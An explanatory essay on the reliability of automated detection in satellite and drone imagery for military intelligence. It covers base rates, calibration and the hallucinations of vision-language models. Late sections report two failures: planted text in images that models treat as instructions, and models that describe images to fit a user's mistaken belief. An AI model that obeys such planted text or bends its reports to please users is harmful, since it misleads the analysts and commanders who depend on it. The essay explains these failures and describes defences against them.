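Retraining on new examples can teach a model to recognise a tank in an unfamiliar kind of image, provided the image contains everything a person would need to recognise it. Retraining can't recover information the image has lost, so it can't reverse every drop in accuracy. Most causes of failure in the field involve both unfamiliarity and lost information, and published experiments help to separate the two.

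**Resolution and sensor.** In *The Effects of Super-Resolution on Object Detection Performance in Satellite Imagery*, Shermeyer and Van Etten (2019) degraded xView images in steps from 30 centimetres per pixel to 4.8 metres and trained detectors for vehicles, aircraft and boats at each resolution. Mean average precision fell from 0.53 at 30 centimetres to 0.11 at 4.8 metres. The detectors were trained and tested on equally coarse images, so unfamiliarity can't explain the drop. At 4.8 metres a car covers about one pixel, so its detail is lost.

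Images from a new sensor can be unfamiliar to a model, even when no detail is lost. Two satellites can have the same pixel size but differ in how they record colours or how their images are sharpened, and a model may have come to depend on one company's processing. Moving from optical images to SAR is a far bigger change, and there is no reason to expect a detector trained on photographs to work on radar images.

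*SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019) isolated the effect of viewing angle by comparing 27 images of the same 665 square kilometres around Atlanta. One satellite took them all within minutes in a single pass, at angles of up to 54 degrees from the vertical, so the buildings, season and weather were the same throughout. Models were scored on finding buildings with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The best model scored about 0.6 on images taken from nearly overhead and about 0.2 at angles beyond 40 degrees. Models also did poorly at angles missing from their training data.

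Accuracy falls at steep viewing angles for more than one reason. The satellite is further from the ground, and pixels grew from about half a metre to about 1.7 metres across. Walls also come into view, and tall buildings hide what stands behind them. Training on slanted images can teach a model what walls look like, but it can't help the model detect a truck hidden behind one. Urgent intelligence images are often slanted because a satellite can photograph a site sooner if it doesn't have to wait until it is overhead.

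**Region and time.** *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested how well models could name the use of a building or piece of land from a satellite image, a task close to one that analysts perform. The models chose from 62 categories, such as airports and hospitals, and were trained on images taken before 2013 from many parts of the world. On new images from the same years, a standard model was right about 60 per cent of the time. On images from 2016 onwards, it was right 53 per cent of the time overall and about 32 per cent of the time in Africa, the worst region.

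An agency that saw only the modest overall loss of about seven points would not know that more than two-thirds of the answers in Africa were wrong. The experiment concerns facilities, not tanks, so its numbers don't apply to Maven, but the pattern resembles what happened with Maven in the Philippines. The experiment also shows that a model can lose accuracy even if nobody changes it, because places change after its training images are taken.

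The public accuracy figures for snow come from Maven, and they weren't measured in a controlled test. Snow can reverse the contrast between a vehicle and the ground, or cover the vehicle's outline. If the algorithms were trained on images of pale vehicles on paler sand, those images didn't prepare them for a dark tank on white ground, though a person could see it easily. More training images should help with that problem, but much less with a tank under half a metre of snow.

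Haze mostly reduces contrast. Scattered light brightens the whole image, and only part of the light from the ground reaches the camera. If 60 per cent gets through, a tank that would differ from its surroundings by 10 units of brightness in clear air differs by 6. Software can stretch the contrast again, but this also amplifies the camera's noise, and the score for a faint vehicle may then fall below the threshold. Manson describes a simpler problem at sea, where some vessels carry a single camera and one drop of spray can disrupt the tracking.

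Laboratory results for new variants of equipment are surprisingly good. In *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016) used MSTAR, a collection of American radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s. Their network identified ten types of target with about 99 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed close to that when they tested a network on versions of the T-72 tank that were absent from its training images. A large change in the radar's viewing angle reduced accuracy to about 96 per cent on four types of target.

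But each MSTAR image was already centred on a vehicle, so the network never had to search for one, and the vehicles stood in the open under controlled conditions. An army at war welds cages onto its tanks, parks them under trees and leaves destroyed ones on the road. A tank without its turret is a good example of the problem, because "tank" may still be the correct label, while what the user needs to know is whether the tank can still fight. (Camouflage meant to deceive a detector is a separate problem from ordinary variation.)

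How much accuracy a user needs also depends on where the detector is used. Bateman and Manson discuss an argument that in a war over Taiwan, once civilian ships had left a declared area of sea, an algorithm might only need to detect that something was there, without identifying the ship. A new variant usually reduces detection accuracy less than identification accuracy. But the argument depends on every civilian boat having left, and, as Manson points out, the user would still need to tell friendly ships from enemy ones.

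### The labels behind the scores

Training and testing both depend on people who mark what is in the images. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the military services. Manson told The Wire China that their work was neither good enough nor consistent, and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried several companies, with varying success. She says labelling problems persist, and that NGA has a $700 million contract out for labelling alone.

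Disagreement between analysts affects scores. Suppose Anna and Ben label the same images. Anna marks 100 vehicles, Ben marks 90, and they agree on 80. If the tester uses Anna's labels as the answer key, Ben has a recall of 80 per cent and a precision of 89 per cent. The two figures swap if Anna is scored against Ben's labels, and neither result shows who was right.

The corps's figure of 84 per cent for human analysts depends on how the testers established where the tanks were. If the tanks were the Army's own, on a training ground, the testers could know exactly where each one stood. If they were Russian tanks in Ukraine, the answer key probably came from other analysts, and part of the remaining 16 per cent may be disagreement between analysts. The same uncertainty would apply to Maven's 60 per cent.

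Wrong labels in a test can also make a model's score too low or too high. Suppose each image needs a yes or no for "tank present", and 10 per cent of the labels in the answer key are wrong. A perfect model would score 90 per cent. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would score 82 per cent if its mistakes were independent of the labellers' (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the cases where both are wrong). If the model had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes, its score would be too high. Claims that a model outperforms humans are therefore hard to check when other humans wrote the answer key.

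Training also needs negative examples, which are images without the target, especially ones that show something similar. Pierson writes that these often matter as much as positive examples. A model trained only on pictures of missile sites is unlikely to learn to tell a launcher under canvas from a lorry carrying pipes. It may flag every long covered object, and a test made up of missile sites wouldn't reveal this. The fault becomes serious when the software searches a whole country, where long covered objects far outnumber real launchers.

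Labels omitted by accident cause a related error. Most training methods treat any part of an image without a box as background. If a labeller marks only nine tanks in a row of ten, the model trains on the tenth as an example of background.

Secrecy makes these problems harder to fix. Pierson explains that relevant images are spread across organisations and levels of classification, and that the rules routinely prevent developers from getting the data they need to retrain models as adversaries adapt. The people who could correct a failure may not be allowed to see the image on which it happened. They can work from a description, but one such as "it missed a tank in snow" gives them far less information than the image would.

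NGA offers a partial remedy in its unclassified data lake, where industry and academic researchers can train models. According to NGA (2025), it holds 1.4 million images from sources that include the commercial radar companies Capella, ICEYE and Umbra. But a secret satellite has a different sensor, and outsiders can't measure how much accuracy a model trained on commercial images loses when it is used on that satellite's images.

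### Foundation models

Pierson argues, without giving figures, that foundation models have already reduced the need for large, specially labelled collections and allow systems to generalise across sensors and environments. Developers first train a foundation model on a huge number of unlabelled images, often by having it predict hidden parts of an image, so that it learns regularities such as how roads continue or shadows fall. They then adapt it to a task with a comparatively small set of labelled examples.

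This approach is attractive for an agency with 50 labelled images of a new launcher. The model has already learned much of what ground looks like from above, so the 50 images only have to train it to recognise the launcher. The approach could also shorten the retraining that Maven needed in Ukraine.

The clearest published gains are in mapping and measurement. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's *DINOv3* on 493 million satellite images at about 60 centimetres per pixel. Meta reports that replacing the model's predecessor with DINOv3 cut the average error in tree height measurements in a region of Kenya from 4.1 metres to 1.2. This result provides little evidence about whether the model can tell a T-72 tank from a T-90.

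Independent comparisons are less encouraging. Marsocci, Jia and colleagues (2024) considered existing tests too easy or too narrow, so they built *PANGAEA*, a benchmark that covers several sensors, resolutions and regions. They found that foundation models for satellite data did not consistently outperform ordinary networks trained from scratch on each task. Most of the tasks involved mapping, such as marking floods or crops, so the results can't show how well these models find vehicles. The results are still evidence against the assumption that training on more of the earth automatically produces a model that works everywhere.

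Some of these models are unsuitable for identifying military vehicles because their training images were too coarse. NASA and IBM originally trained their Prithvi model on images at 30 metres per pixel, which is sharp enough for burn scars and floods, but a tank in such an image is less than a quarter of a pixel long. A model trained on sharper images avoids this limit, but it still needs labelled examples to learn to identify vehicles correctly, and tests on new places and new variants to measure how often it is wrong.

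## Why most alarms can be false when targets are rare

A detector that is rarely wrong can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency searches 100,000 square kilometres for mobile missile launchers. The software treats each square kilometre as a cell, and 20 cells contain one launcher each. The detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, meaning it raises an alarm in one of every hundred empty cells.

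The detector finds 18 of the 20 launchers. But it also raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the 99,980 empty cells, or about 1,000. Only 18 of the roughly 1,018 alarms are real, so precision is 1.8 per cent.

The general formula follows from the same counting. If π is the share of cells that contain a launcher (the base rate), *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

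The numerator is the share of all cells that contain a launcher and set off an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are empty but set one off. This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence, and it is easier to use with odds. Before the search, the odds that a given cell contains a launcher are about 1 to 5,000. An alarm multiplies them by *r*/*f*, here 90, so they become 90 to 5,000. The alarm is strong evidence, but a launcher was so unlikely beforehand that the cell is probably still empty.

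Better recall hardly improves precision. A detector that found all 20 launchers would have a precision of 2 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent leaves about 10 false alarms and raises precision to 64 per cent. Narrowing the search can help as much. If other intelligence places all the launchers within 1,000 cells, the original detector raises about 10 false alarms there, and precision is 65 per cent. If that intelligence is wrong, however, the search could miss a launcher outside those cells.

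### Missile sites and gas wells

In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China containing 16 known missile sites. They trained a detector on 101 sites elsewhere in China and 404 places a few kilometres from them. In cross-validation it recognised 99 per cent of the sites and wrongly flagged 0.25 per cent of the other places, so its precision, the share of flagged places that were missile sites, was about 99 per cent. In the search it found all 16 sites but also flagged 338 other places, so its precision was 4.5 per cent.

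The detector hadn't become more error-prone. It responded to only about one in 10,000 of the 19.7 million overlapping image pieces it examined. But the test had one missile site for every four other places, while the search area had one for every 5,600 square kilometres.

Gas wells, by contrast, are common. In *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)*, Chern, Groener and colleagues (2020) tested Lockheed Martin's own software on images covering 1,017 square kilometres with 1,312 fracking wells. Recall was 90 per cent and precision 84 per cent. Those figures imply about 225 false alarms, or one for every 4.5 square kilometres. This rate is some 60 times that of the missile search, but precision was far higher because there were so many more targets in each square kilometre.

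The false-alarm rate also varies from area to area, so a rate measured in one can be badly wrong for another. At the rate in that test, a search of all 119,000 square kilometres of Pennsylvania would raise about 26,000 false alarms, but the software reported only 3,200 wells there in total. Areas with many wells presumably also have more cleared pads and access roads that look like wells.

In an earlier study that Cannaday and colleagues built on, people reviewed about 2,100 candidate missile sites in 42 minutes. At that speed, they could review the 354 candidates in the later search in about seven minutes, which is little time for finding every site. If the same list were reported without human review, about nineteen in twenty of its missile sites would be false.

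Cannaday and colleagues then reduced the false alarms by searching around each candidate for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, and combining the results with a small neural network. One version kept all 16 sites and left 39 false alarms, for a precision of 29 per cent. Another reached 58 per cent but missed one site. The researchers tried more than 200 combinations and reported the best ones on the same 16 sites, so these figures probably overstate the method's performance a little.

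### A second sensor

Agencies usually want another source before they believe an alarm. Suppose a radar satellite covers the same 100,000 cells, with the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first sensor, and the agency keeps only the cells where both sensors raise an alarm.

If the two sensors' errors are independent, a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. The second sensor then confirms 90 per cent of the 18 real alarms, or about 16, and 1 per cent of the 1,000 false ones, or 10. Precision rises from 1.8 to 62 per cent, but requiring both sensors to agree misses about two more launchers than using the first alone.

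Now suppose half of the first sensor's false alarms recur in the second because something on the ground triggers both. Those 500 all remain, along with 1 per cent of the other 500, which recur by chance. That leaves about 505 false alarms and a precision of 3 per cent.

| Share of false alarms that recur for a shared reason | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 62% |
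| 1 per cent | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| 5 per cent | 16 | 60 | 21% |
| Half | 16 | 505 | 3% |

Confirming an alarm is useful only to the extent that the confirmation is independent of the original alarm. By the table's figures, if just six in every thousand false alarms recur for a shared reason, half of the confirmed alarms are false.

Whether a second detector repeats an error depends on the error's cause. Haze that confuses an optical camera does not affect radar, but a lorry carrying pipes looks long and metallic to both. Two detectors may also share mistakes because they learned from the same labels, and running one model on two similar images gives even less independent evidence. An agency could measure the overlap by checking how many of one sensor's known false alarms the other repeats. Cannaday and colleagues left combining optical and radar detections to future work, so their results don't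 show how independent the two are. But they suggest that even a single set of optical images can provide some useful confirmation, since most of the places wrongly flagged as missile sites lacked the right equipment.

### Warning and targeting need different thresholds

Since a lower threshold trades misses for false alarms, the right setting depends on what each error costs. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, acting on it makes sense when *p* × (cost of a miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). That happens when *p* is above

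cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In warning work, acting on an alarm may only mean opening an image. If missing a launcher is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a minute of an analyst's time, any alarm with more than a 0.1 per cent probability of being real is worth checking. The alarms in the first example, at 1.8 per cent, are well above that threshold. The practical limit is time, since checking all 1,018 alarms at a minute each would take about 17 hours.

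In targeting, acting on an alarm may mean a strike. If hitting the wrong object is 99 times as bad as letting one launcher escape, a strike is justified only when the probability that the object is a launcher exceeds 99 per cent. Even two independent sensors give a probability of only 62 per cent. Nobody can say precisely how much worse one error is than the other in either case, but any plausible ratios put the two thresholds far apart.

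Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that both warning and positive identification are a "no-fail mission". No single threshold can prevent failures in both, because a threshold low enough to avoid misses also produces false alarms. Lockheed Martin's software defaults to the threshold with the highest F1, a compromise between misses and false alarms that suits neither use especially well, though users can change it.

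If the software deletes low-scoring detections before it distributes the rest, a targeting cell can still raise the threshold, but a warning analyst can't lower it to see what was deleted. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that the same score can mean different things after a model is retrained, so requirements should specify error rates, and developers should set the threshold again for every new version. That is a lot of work if troops are training new models in hours, as NGA intends with GAMBLER.

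### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule requires a probability, but a raw score may not be one. Testers check this with a reliability diagram. They sort predictions into bins by score, as *Socrates Loss* (2026) describes, then plot each bin's accuracy against its average score. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the model is overconfident.

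Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, *n* is the number of predictions in a bin and *N* is the total. Here is an invented case with 100 detections:

| Detections in the bin | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
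| 20 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by nine percentage points.

A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. Software that gave every cell in the launcher search a probability of 0.02 per cent would be perfectly calibrated and would find nothing. ECE also covers only the detections a model makes. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that ordinary detectors give no probability that a region is empty, so there is none to calibrate. If a detector draws no boxes on an image, its output therefore doesn't give the probability that no launcher is there.

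A confidence score that is accurate in a balanced test can be far too high when targets are rare. If half the images in a test contain a launcher, and detections that score 0.99 are right 99 per cent of the time, the odds that such a detection is real are 99 to 1. In the launcher search, the starting odds are 1 to 5,000 instead of even, so the same score means odds of 99 to 5,000, or a probability of about 2 per cent. This holds even if the launchers and the empty ground look exactly as they did in the test.

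The simplest fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A model produces raw outputs, called logits, before converting them into scores between 0 and 1. Engineers divide all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen to make the scores fit the outcomes on labelled images not used in training. With two classes and a temperature of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.55. Accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, because the highest-scoring class doesn't change.

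Object detectors are harder to calibrate than models that classify whole images. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) found that detectors were miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and that calibration methods designed for whole-image classifiers worked less well on them. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that a detector in a new setting may be overconfident about one class or region and underconfident about another. A single temperature can't correct both errors, and choosing one properly requires labelled images from the new setting, which an agency may not have.

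### Overconfidence under cloud

Published work on overhead imagery has mostly ignored calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) examined 152 papers on foundation models for satellite data and found that none reported a calibration measure. Where the papers mentioned calibration, they meant calibration of the sensor.

The researchers then tested how well 16 pretrained models could name the type of scene in four collections of overhead images. On clean images the models were right about 84 per cent of the time, and expected calibration error (ECE) was typically below 0.04. They then added simulated cloud at five levels. At the middle level, accuracy fell to 34 per cent and ECE exceeded 0.2 for 15 of the 16 models. At the highest level, with cloud over the whole scene, accuracy was 15 per cent and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Simulated sensor noise did even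 more damage, and motion blur much less.

Accuracy inevitably fell, because cloud hides image details the models rely on. More worryingly, confidence didn't fall with it, and nearly all the models became overconfident. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, could not correct this. A different kind of classifier, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved expected calibration error (ECE) under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Sending the least confident answers to a person didn't solve the problem either, because many wrong answers had high confidence.

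Training on satellite images, if anything, made calibration worse. On two collections where every model received the same colour images, the satellite-trained models had an expected calibration error of 0.44 under moderate cloud, against 0.25 for models trained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues hypothesise that satellite training teaches a model to ignore disturbances, so cloud has little effect on its internal representation of a scene or on its confidence.

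*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* had found that the models best calibrated on familiar images also tend to be the best calibrated on unfamiliar ones. But in the cloud experiment, the calibration rankings in clear weather and under cloud had almost nothing in common, so an agency that picked the best-calibrated model in clear weather would have learned very little about which one to trust under cloud. The experiment used simulated damage and whole scenes, so its figures don't transfer directly to a launcher detector.

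Some models stay well calibrated under cloud, though. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) describes models that map land cover from combined optical and radar images and were trained specifically for cloudy scenes. The best one had an ECE of 0.0053 in cloudy areas and 0.0065 in clear ones. Two other models were somewhat overconfident under cloud, but their ECE was still below 0.02. Radar gave these models information about ground that the cloud hid from the camera. However, these results are for single pixels, and good calibration on pixels doesn't guarantee good calibration on whole objects or regions.

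### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled vehicles that the model didn't train on. They note the score the model gave each vehicle's correct type, and find the score that 90 of the 99 reach, say 0.15. The software then reports every type that scores at least 0.15. If a new vehicle gets 0.55 for T-72, 0.30 for T-90 and less than 0.10 for anything else, the report is "T-72 or T-90". A poor model still meets the 90 per cent target, but only by producing longer lists. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes how to produce a similar range for the edges of a detector's box.

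The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that the new images are as if drawn from the same pool as the calibration images. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) calls this assumption minimal, but it is much harder to meet when an adversary decides what the images show than with a runway camera. In experiments on medical images, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage fell short of the guarantee when the kind of image changed, and also when only the frequency of each class changed. The guarantee is also an average over all classes, so if 20 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, the sets could omit the right answer for every launcher and still meet the 90 per cent target.

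*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a version built for geographic differences on satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. It keeps separate calibration data for each of five continental regions and uses the data from the region that best matches the new image. With a target of 90 per cent, the sets of possible labels included the correct one 88.6 per cent of the time. Sets were larger for Asia and Europe, which were harder than the other regions. The median set held about seven labels. A list of seven possible facility types may help an analyst decide where to look, but it is not enough to justify a strike.

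### From a score to "likely"

Finished intelligence usually expresses probability in words. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for analytic writing, "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "almost certain" means 95 to 99 and "almost no chance" means 1 to 5. Software could apply those ranges automatically, but it would need a calibrated probability, corrected for how rare the object is. Otherwise it would label the score of 0.99 in the launcher search "almost certain" when the correct phrase is "almost no chance".

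Even a correct translation of a probability into words loses information. Probabilities of 56 and 79 per cent both become "likely", although the odds are about 1.3 to 1 and nearly 4 to 1 respectively. Readers can also apply the word to the wrong claim. If a report lists twelve vehicles and each detection has a 70 per cent chance of being real, every vehicle is "likely", but the expected number of real vehicles is between eight and nine. The chance that all twelve are real is only 1.4 per cent if the errors are independent, so "twelve vehicles, likely" would badly mislead a reader who applied "likely" to the total.

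A detector's confidence score estimates how probable its answer is, while an analyst's "high confidence" normally describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that something is only 60 per cent probable. If software turned a score of 0.95 into "high confidence", the label would imply strong evidence even if the score came from one hazy image.

A later reader can't recover the lost figures either. Two reports of a "likely" launcher may come from independent sensors or from the same image, and the reader can't tell which from the word alone. An analyst could instead write, "About six in ten alarms of this kind, from this sensor, have turned out to be launchers." This is clumsier, but a commander can weigh it against the consequences of being wrong.

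## Reads written by language models that see images

A vision-language model generates sentences directly from an image, whereas a detector produces boxes and scores that other software turns into a sentence. An analyst can give the model two images of an army base and ask whether there are any missile launchers and what has changed since Tuesday. The output might be, "Two launchers stand beside the northern hangar, and one of them has arrived since Tuesday."

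That answer contains claims about type, number, position and change. Any of them could be wrong while the rest are right, and the analyst cannot tell from the sentence which, if any, are wrong.

### From pixels to words

An image encoder, itself a neural network, cuts the picture into small squares, often about 14 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers describing its contents. A projection layer converts these lists into the form in which the language model handles words. The language model takes in the converted squares along with the question and predicts the first word of the answer, then the second word given the first, and so on. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write the whole system as

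*y* = *f*ₗ(*f*ᵥ(*I*), *f*ₜ(*p*))

where *I* is the image, *p* the question and *y* the answer. The encoder and projection together are *f*ᵥ, *f*ₜ converts the question's text, and *f*ₗ is the language model.

This formula does not require each word of the answer to depend on the image. The language model has learned from its training text that descriptions of army bases usually mention vehicles, so it can mention them even when the squares contain little useful information.

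Small objects make this more likely. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a tank covers about two squares. If software first shrinks the image to a third of its width to fit the model, the tank measures 8 pixels by 4 and shares a square with the ground around it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, trace most errors on overhead images to the model either not locating the part of the image that the question is about, or locating it when the object is too small or unclear to recognise.

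Language models that see images are attractive because analysts do not have to define a class of object in advance, label examples or train a new detector. An analyst could ask the model about long objects under canvas, have it compare this month's image with last month's, or request a one-paragraph summary.

The analyst loses the box and the score. The model gives each possible next word a probability, but this can't replace the score. If "launchers" gets 0.9 after "Two", that figure measures how strongly the model favours the word given the text so far, including any mistakes in it, rather than the chance that a launcher is there. An agency therefore can't simply set a threshold on it.

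### NGA's plans

In May 2025 Whitworth said that NGA was starting to train "the best industry models" on its own body of reporting, according to MeriTalk (2025). The article doesn't identify whose models these are. The only company it names is Palantir, for the Maven Smart System, which has its own language model. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Whitworth says he wants to combine text and images so people can "ask questions about geospatial environments".

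NGA also says on an undated page that it is preparing to give generative AI to trained users, including analysts in all mission areas. It calls human oversight essential but gives no accuracy figures.

Training on NGA's reports should teach a model the agency's vocabulary and what its analysts consider worth mentioning. But a finished report often draws on intercepts, human sources or earlier images, so it may name a missile that nobody could identify from the picture alone. A model trained on the picture and the report together could learn to name missiles it can't identify from the picture. It is not public whether NGA, before training, separates what analysts saw in the picture from what they learned elsewhere.

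### Invented objects

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a statement that the image doesn't support. To measure how common hallucinations are, Liu, Zhang and colleagues built RSHBench, a set of 371 questions about overhead images. Each model tested wrote out its reasoning as well as its answer. Three other AI models then judged, by majority vote, whether the image supported what the tested model had written.

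| Model | Answers with any unsupported claim | Unsupported object | Unsupported attribute, e.g. colour | Unsupported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 30% | 27% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 33% | 32% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 | 56% | 41% | 28% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61% | 44% | 32% | 15% |

These percentages are shares of answers rather than sentences, so a model that gives longer answers has more chances to make an error in each one. That may be why GPT-4o has the same figure, 48 per cent, as the much smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B. The judges are fallible too. When two of them agreed, the third agreed with them between 79 and 93 per cent of the time, depending on the judge.

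*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can reach the right answer through reasoning that the image contradicts. Tests that mark only the final answer don't detect such errors, but the errors matter in intelligence work. For example, a model might correctly report that a hangar is in use but cite as evidence two trucks outside that aren't there, and someone may copy the trucks into the next report.

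### Wrong counts and wrong places

These models are consistently poor at counting. *SQuID* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 29.6 per cent of 1,054 counting questions correctly, and 18 per cent of those about vehicles. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing alone would get some right. In *GeoSolver* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was right between 25 and 52 per cent of the time, depending on the test, and its average error on the hardest test was ten objects. A count in a model's read is therefore weak evidence of the actual number.

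*OmniEarth* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of how well models locate objects, testing 19 models on images from more than 400 cities. Each model had to draw a box around a named object, and any box that overlapped the correct one by at least half was accepted. With one prominent object in the scene, GPT-4o succeeded 17 per cent of the time and the open model InternVL3.5-38B 70 per cent. When the models had to pick out one object among several from a description, as an analyst would with "the launcher beside the northern hangar", GPT-4o fell to 4 per cent and InternVL3.5-38B to 14. GLM-4.6V scored 63 per cent on this harder task, so it is possible for a general model, but skill varies widely between models.

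GPT-4o did far better, at 75 per cent, on multiple-choice questions about how objects are arranged. But success on such questions may owe a good deal to the wording of the options, so the score does not establish that the model sees the layout and merely draws it badly. When Fu and colleagues put their questions to models without showing them the image, some scored about as well as before, especially models built for overhead imagery.

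### False premises and unreadable images

Models tend to agree with the premise of a question, so an analyst who asks "Where is the launcher?" may be given a location even when there is no launcher. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RSHallu*, wrote test questions of this kind, such as asking for the position of a ship in an image without ships. According to *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (2025), models do this because most training questions for overhead images ask about objects that are present, which leaves few training examples in which the right answer is that there is no such object.

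Fu and colleagues tested whether models reject objects that don't exist and notice ones that are missing. Models earned full marks for choosing all the correct options and half marks for choosing only some of them, provided they chose no wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 76 per cent, Gemini 2.0 Flash 61, GPT-4o 52 and GLM-4.6V 15. GLM-4.6V was among the best at drawing boxes around objects, so a model that reliably locates real objects may still accept imaginary ones.

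A user can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which isn't about overhead imagery, distinguishes several ways this happens. In one, the model describes the picture to fit the user's mistaken belief. In another, it reasons to the right answer, then switches to the user's wrong one without citing anything new in the image. The first is harder to catch because the description looks like independent visual evidence. An analyst who suspects a launcher and mentions it in the question may get a description that only reflects that suspicion.

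No benchmark cited here directly measures how often a model confidently describes an image too poor to read. The nearest figures come from *OmniEarth*. On images degraded by blur, noise, haze or compression, GPT-4o answered 46 per cent of questions correctly. On questions about an image's condition, such as whether it was usable or what obscured it, GPT-4o was right 60 per cent of the time and the best model 68 per cent. So a model often fails to identify an image as unreliable. The failure was starker in Fu and colleagues' test without images, where the models often still gave plausible answers.

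All these rates are for models that their makers have since replaced. The newest closed models with results above are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. RSHBench used Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 only as judges, so it gives no error rates for them.

Newer models may well do better. On MME-RealWorld-RS, a test of position, colour and count in overhead images, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38 per cent in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, in March 2026. Its successor of similar size, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 62 per cent in the October paper on faithful reasoning, which shares several authors. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain, because GPT-4o's score fell from 28 to 21 per cent between the two papers even though the model hadn't changed. The papers presumably used different prompts or scoring.

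### Text in the picture

Images can contain writing, such as numbers on a hangar roof, a ship's name, or labels that an earlier analyst or program added. Much of this writing is useful evidence, but the encoder passes it to the language model in the same form as the rest of the image, and the model can give the words more weight than the object they appear on. *CHAI* shows that a language model can even treat such words as instructions.

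*Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 models on ordinary photographs by an average of 26 per cent. According to *QuISE* (2026), the text's meaning matters more than its appearance. Such text differs from the computed patterns that fool detectors because a person can read it too and may see nothing odd about it.

At least one study has tested planted text in overhead imagery. Using drone views, Burbano and colleagues found that GPT-4o mistook an ordinary car for the target vehicle in 92 per cent of cases with planted text, and in none without it. Satellite images are probably less exposed, because letters have to be metres tall before a satellite can resolve them. That limit doesn't apply to labels added to the image afterwards. If a detector has wrongly marked a lorry "launcher" and the label is part of the picture, a vision-language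 model may repeat the error, and its read will look like independent confirmation of the detector's.

One defence is to check any text in an image against the rest of the scene. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a simulated drone choosing a roof to land on. One roof has a sign marking it as safe, but people are standing on it, so the added check rejects the sign. This is a single example, and the check works because the contradiction is visible. It would miss a false name on a ship of the right type, because nothing else in the scene would contradict the name.

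### Boxes, tools and refusals

The most direct way to let analysts check a written read is to link each sentence to a marked region of the image, which researchers call grounding. An analyst who clicks on "two launchers" and sees a box around two lorries can correct the report in seconds. General models draw these boxes poorly, but special training helps a great deal. In 68 per cent of cases on one test set, *GeoSolver*'s own model drew a box that overlapped the correct one by at least three quarters.

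Grounding can also happen before the model answers. RADAR, the method in *Seeing Clearly without Training*, compares the squares the model weights heavily for the question with those it weights heavily when describing the whole scene. It crops the image to the area where the difference is concentrated, repeats the step to find finer detail, and gives the model both the full image and the close-up. If the weights are too spread out to identify an area, it leaves the image uncropped. On GeoZero, a model for overhead images, RADAR cut the share of answers with unsupported claims from 50 to 39 per cent. It needs access to the model's internal workings, so an agency that rents a closed model couldn't use it without the provider's help.

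Some sentences can't be tied to a particular region of the image. "There are no launchers at this site" is a claim about the whole image, so someone has to search all of it to check. Grounding therefore helps with false alarms much more than with misses.

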